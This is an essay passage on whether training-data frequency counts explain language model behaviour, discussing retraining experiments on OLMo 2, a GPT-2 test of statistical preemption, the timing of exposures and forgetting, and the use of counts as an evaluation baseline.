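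A developer could publish perfect word counts for trillions of pretraining tokens and still leave out the much smaller dataset that determines this answer. Counts for the post-training data alone would not be enough either. When told that it was a different year, a version of the model gave that year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched only 1.7% of the time.

### Editing the training text

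More direct evidence comes from changing the counts and training again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified facts that OLMo 2 models had just learned at a given checkpoint, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned both names in the next batch of text, and repeated that part of training.

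The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer for each relation. Replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented the learning completely, but it meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when replacing only those that mentioned both. The experiment doesn't show that models can learn such facts without ever seeing the two names together, because earlier batches still contained the pairs.

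Repeating the training on the same text in the same order also gave slightly different results, which the researchers attribute to how the work is divided among processors. So even a complete record of the training text would not fully determine what a model learns.

Another experiment suggests that equal changes in frequency can have unequal effects. English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" but not "she donated the library the books", although "she gave the library the books" is fine. One theory, called statistical preemption, is that people learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second would have served. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this on language models, measuring a model's preference as the difference in surprisal between the two forms:

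ΔS = surprisal of the less usual form − surprisal of the usual form

In existing models, a verb's total frequency, which is all a word list gives, was only weakly related to ΔS after controlling for the share of its uses in the usual form (r = 0.24). That share was a much better predictor of ΔS (r = 0.72).

The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on 5,000 artificial sentences for each of several conditions, using ten verbs with a moderate preference for one form.

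| Fine-tuning data | Change in ΔS (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Less usual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Ten other verbs, with balanced data | +0.03 |

Tripling the usual form had about 2.5 times the effect of tripling the other form, and the direction was the same in all five repetitions. Guo and colleagues interpret this as support for preemption, but they concede a simpler explanation. The usual form was already more common in GPT-2's pretraining data, so tripling it reinforced a pattern the model had learned, while tripling the other form had to counteract that pattern.

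The design also makes some results hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the exact mix of sentences. If "three times as frequent" means three sentences in the less usual form for every one in the usual form, data dominated by the less usual form moved the model less than balanced data did, which is odd. If it means tripling the verb's natural frequency in the less usual form, a verb with 79 usual uses for every 21 others would end up with 79 for every 63, so the usual form would still be more common. It is also unclear why balanced data changed the model's preference for the target verbs but not for the ten others, which started with almost the same average ΔS.

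The paper also has a problem with its references, crediting one of its sets of human ratings to a study of how attention affects judgements of frequency and duration. The experiment suggests that the effect of extra examples depends on what a model has already learned, but it used one small model and few verbs.

### When the text appears

An exposure count records how often a pattern appears in training but not when. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates the effect of timing with 10,000 simple memories. Each occurrence of a pattern strengthens its memory, and all memories fade by 1.5% every 32 updates. If each occurrence moves a memory a fifth of the way towards full strength, ten in quick succession raise it from 0 to about 0.89. After another 3,200 updates without the pattern, it falls to about 0.20. If the same ten occurrences came at the end of training, the count would be the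 same but the memory would finish at about 0.89.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training text up to 256 times each. The models could forget text that appeared only early in training. They also memorised text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion, so readers need relative frequencies as well as totals.

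Timing mattered less in a shorter stage of training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, inserting documents chosen by coin flip from matched pairs. They compared the result with the official model, which had the same data in the same order apart from these documents. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. But a document's timing made little difference to its effect on the finished model, probably because the early documents had more influence at first, when each update changed the model more.

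The number of exposures predicted the size of the effect well, and for scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions. After post-training, 89% of the effect remained. Post-training can therefore change what a model gives as the current year while preserving most of the effect of particular documents.

But counting copies of a document misses the influence of similar documents. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data also became more predictable, by 0.042 on a logarithmic scale, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper once added only another 0.023.

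### Counts as a baseline

Researchers who want developers to publish counts can reply that counts are a baseline and were never meant as a full description of a model. On this view, one should check how much of a model's behaviour the counts predict before crediting the model with an ability.

This reply is convincing for the year implied by verb tense. A table of phrase counts switches from "was" to "will" at nearly the same year as a model does, so the model's switch need not mean that it has a sense of the present. The reply also works for early training, when frequency explains most of a model's word predictions and many of its choices between countries.

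A baseline is just as useful when a model outperforms it. China occurs about 441 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, so a model could correctly answer that China is larger just by picking the more frequent name. A correct answer about France and Brazil is better evidence that the model knows the countries' areas. An evaluator needs the counts to tell which questions are more demanding.

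The table has to contain the relevant counts for this to work. In the study by Guo and colleagues, replacing the share of uses in the usual form with a raw count of that form lowered the variance explained from 68% to 41%. Calculating either the share or the count requires a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence. Unigram cross-entropy, which uses only single words, failed to rank corpora correctly on a grammar test. A model that beats a single-word baseline may still be relying on longer sequences, so an evaluator would need n-gram counts to rule that out.

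The reply fails when the cause lies outside the corpus the developer counted. Post-training determines the year that a finished assistant states, so pretraining counts can't provide a baseline for it. The counts also can't explain a difference between a small and a large model trained on the same text, such as the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.
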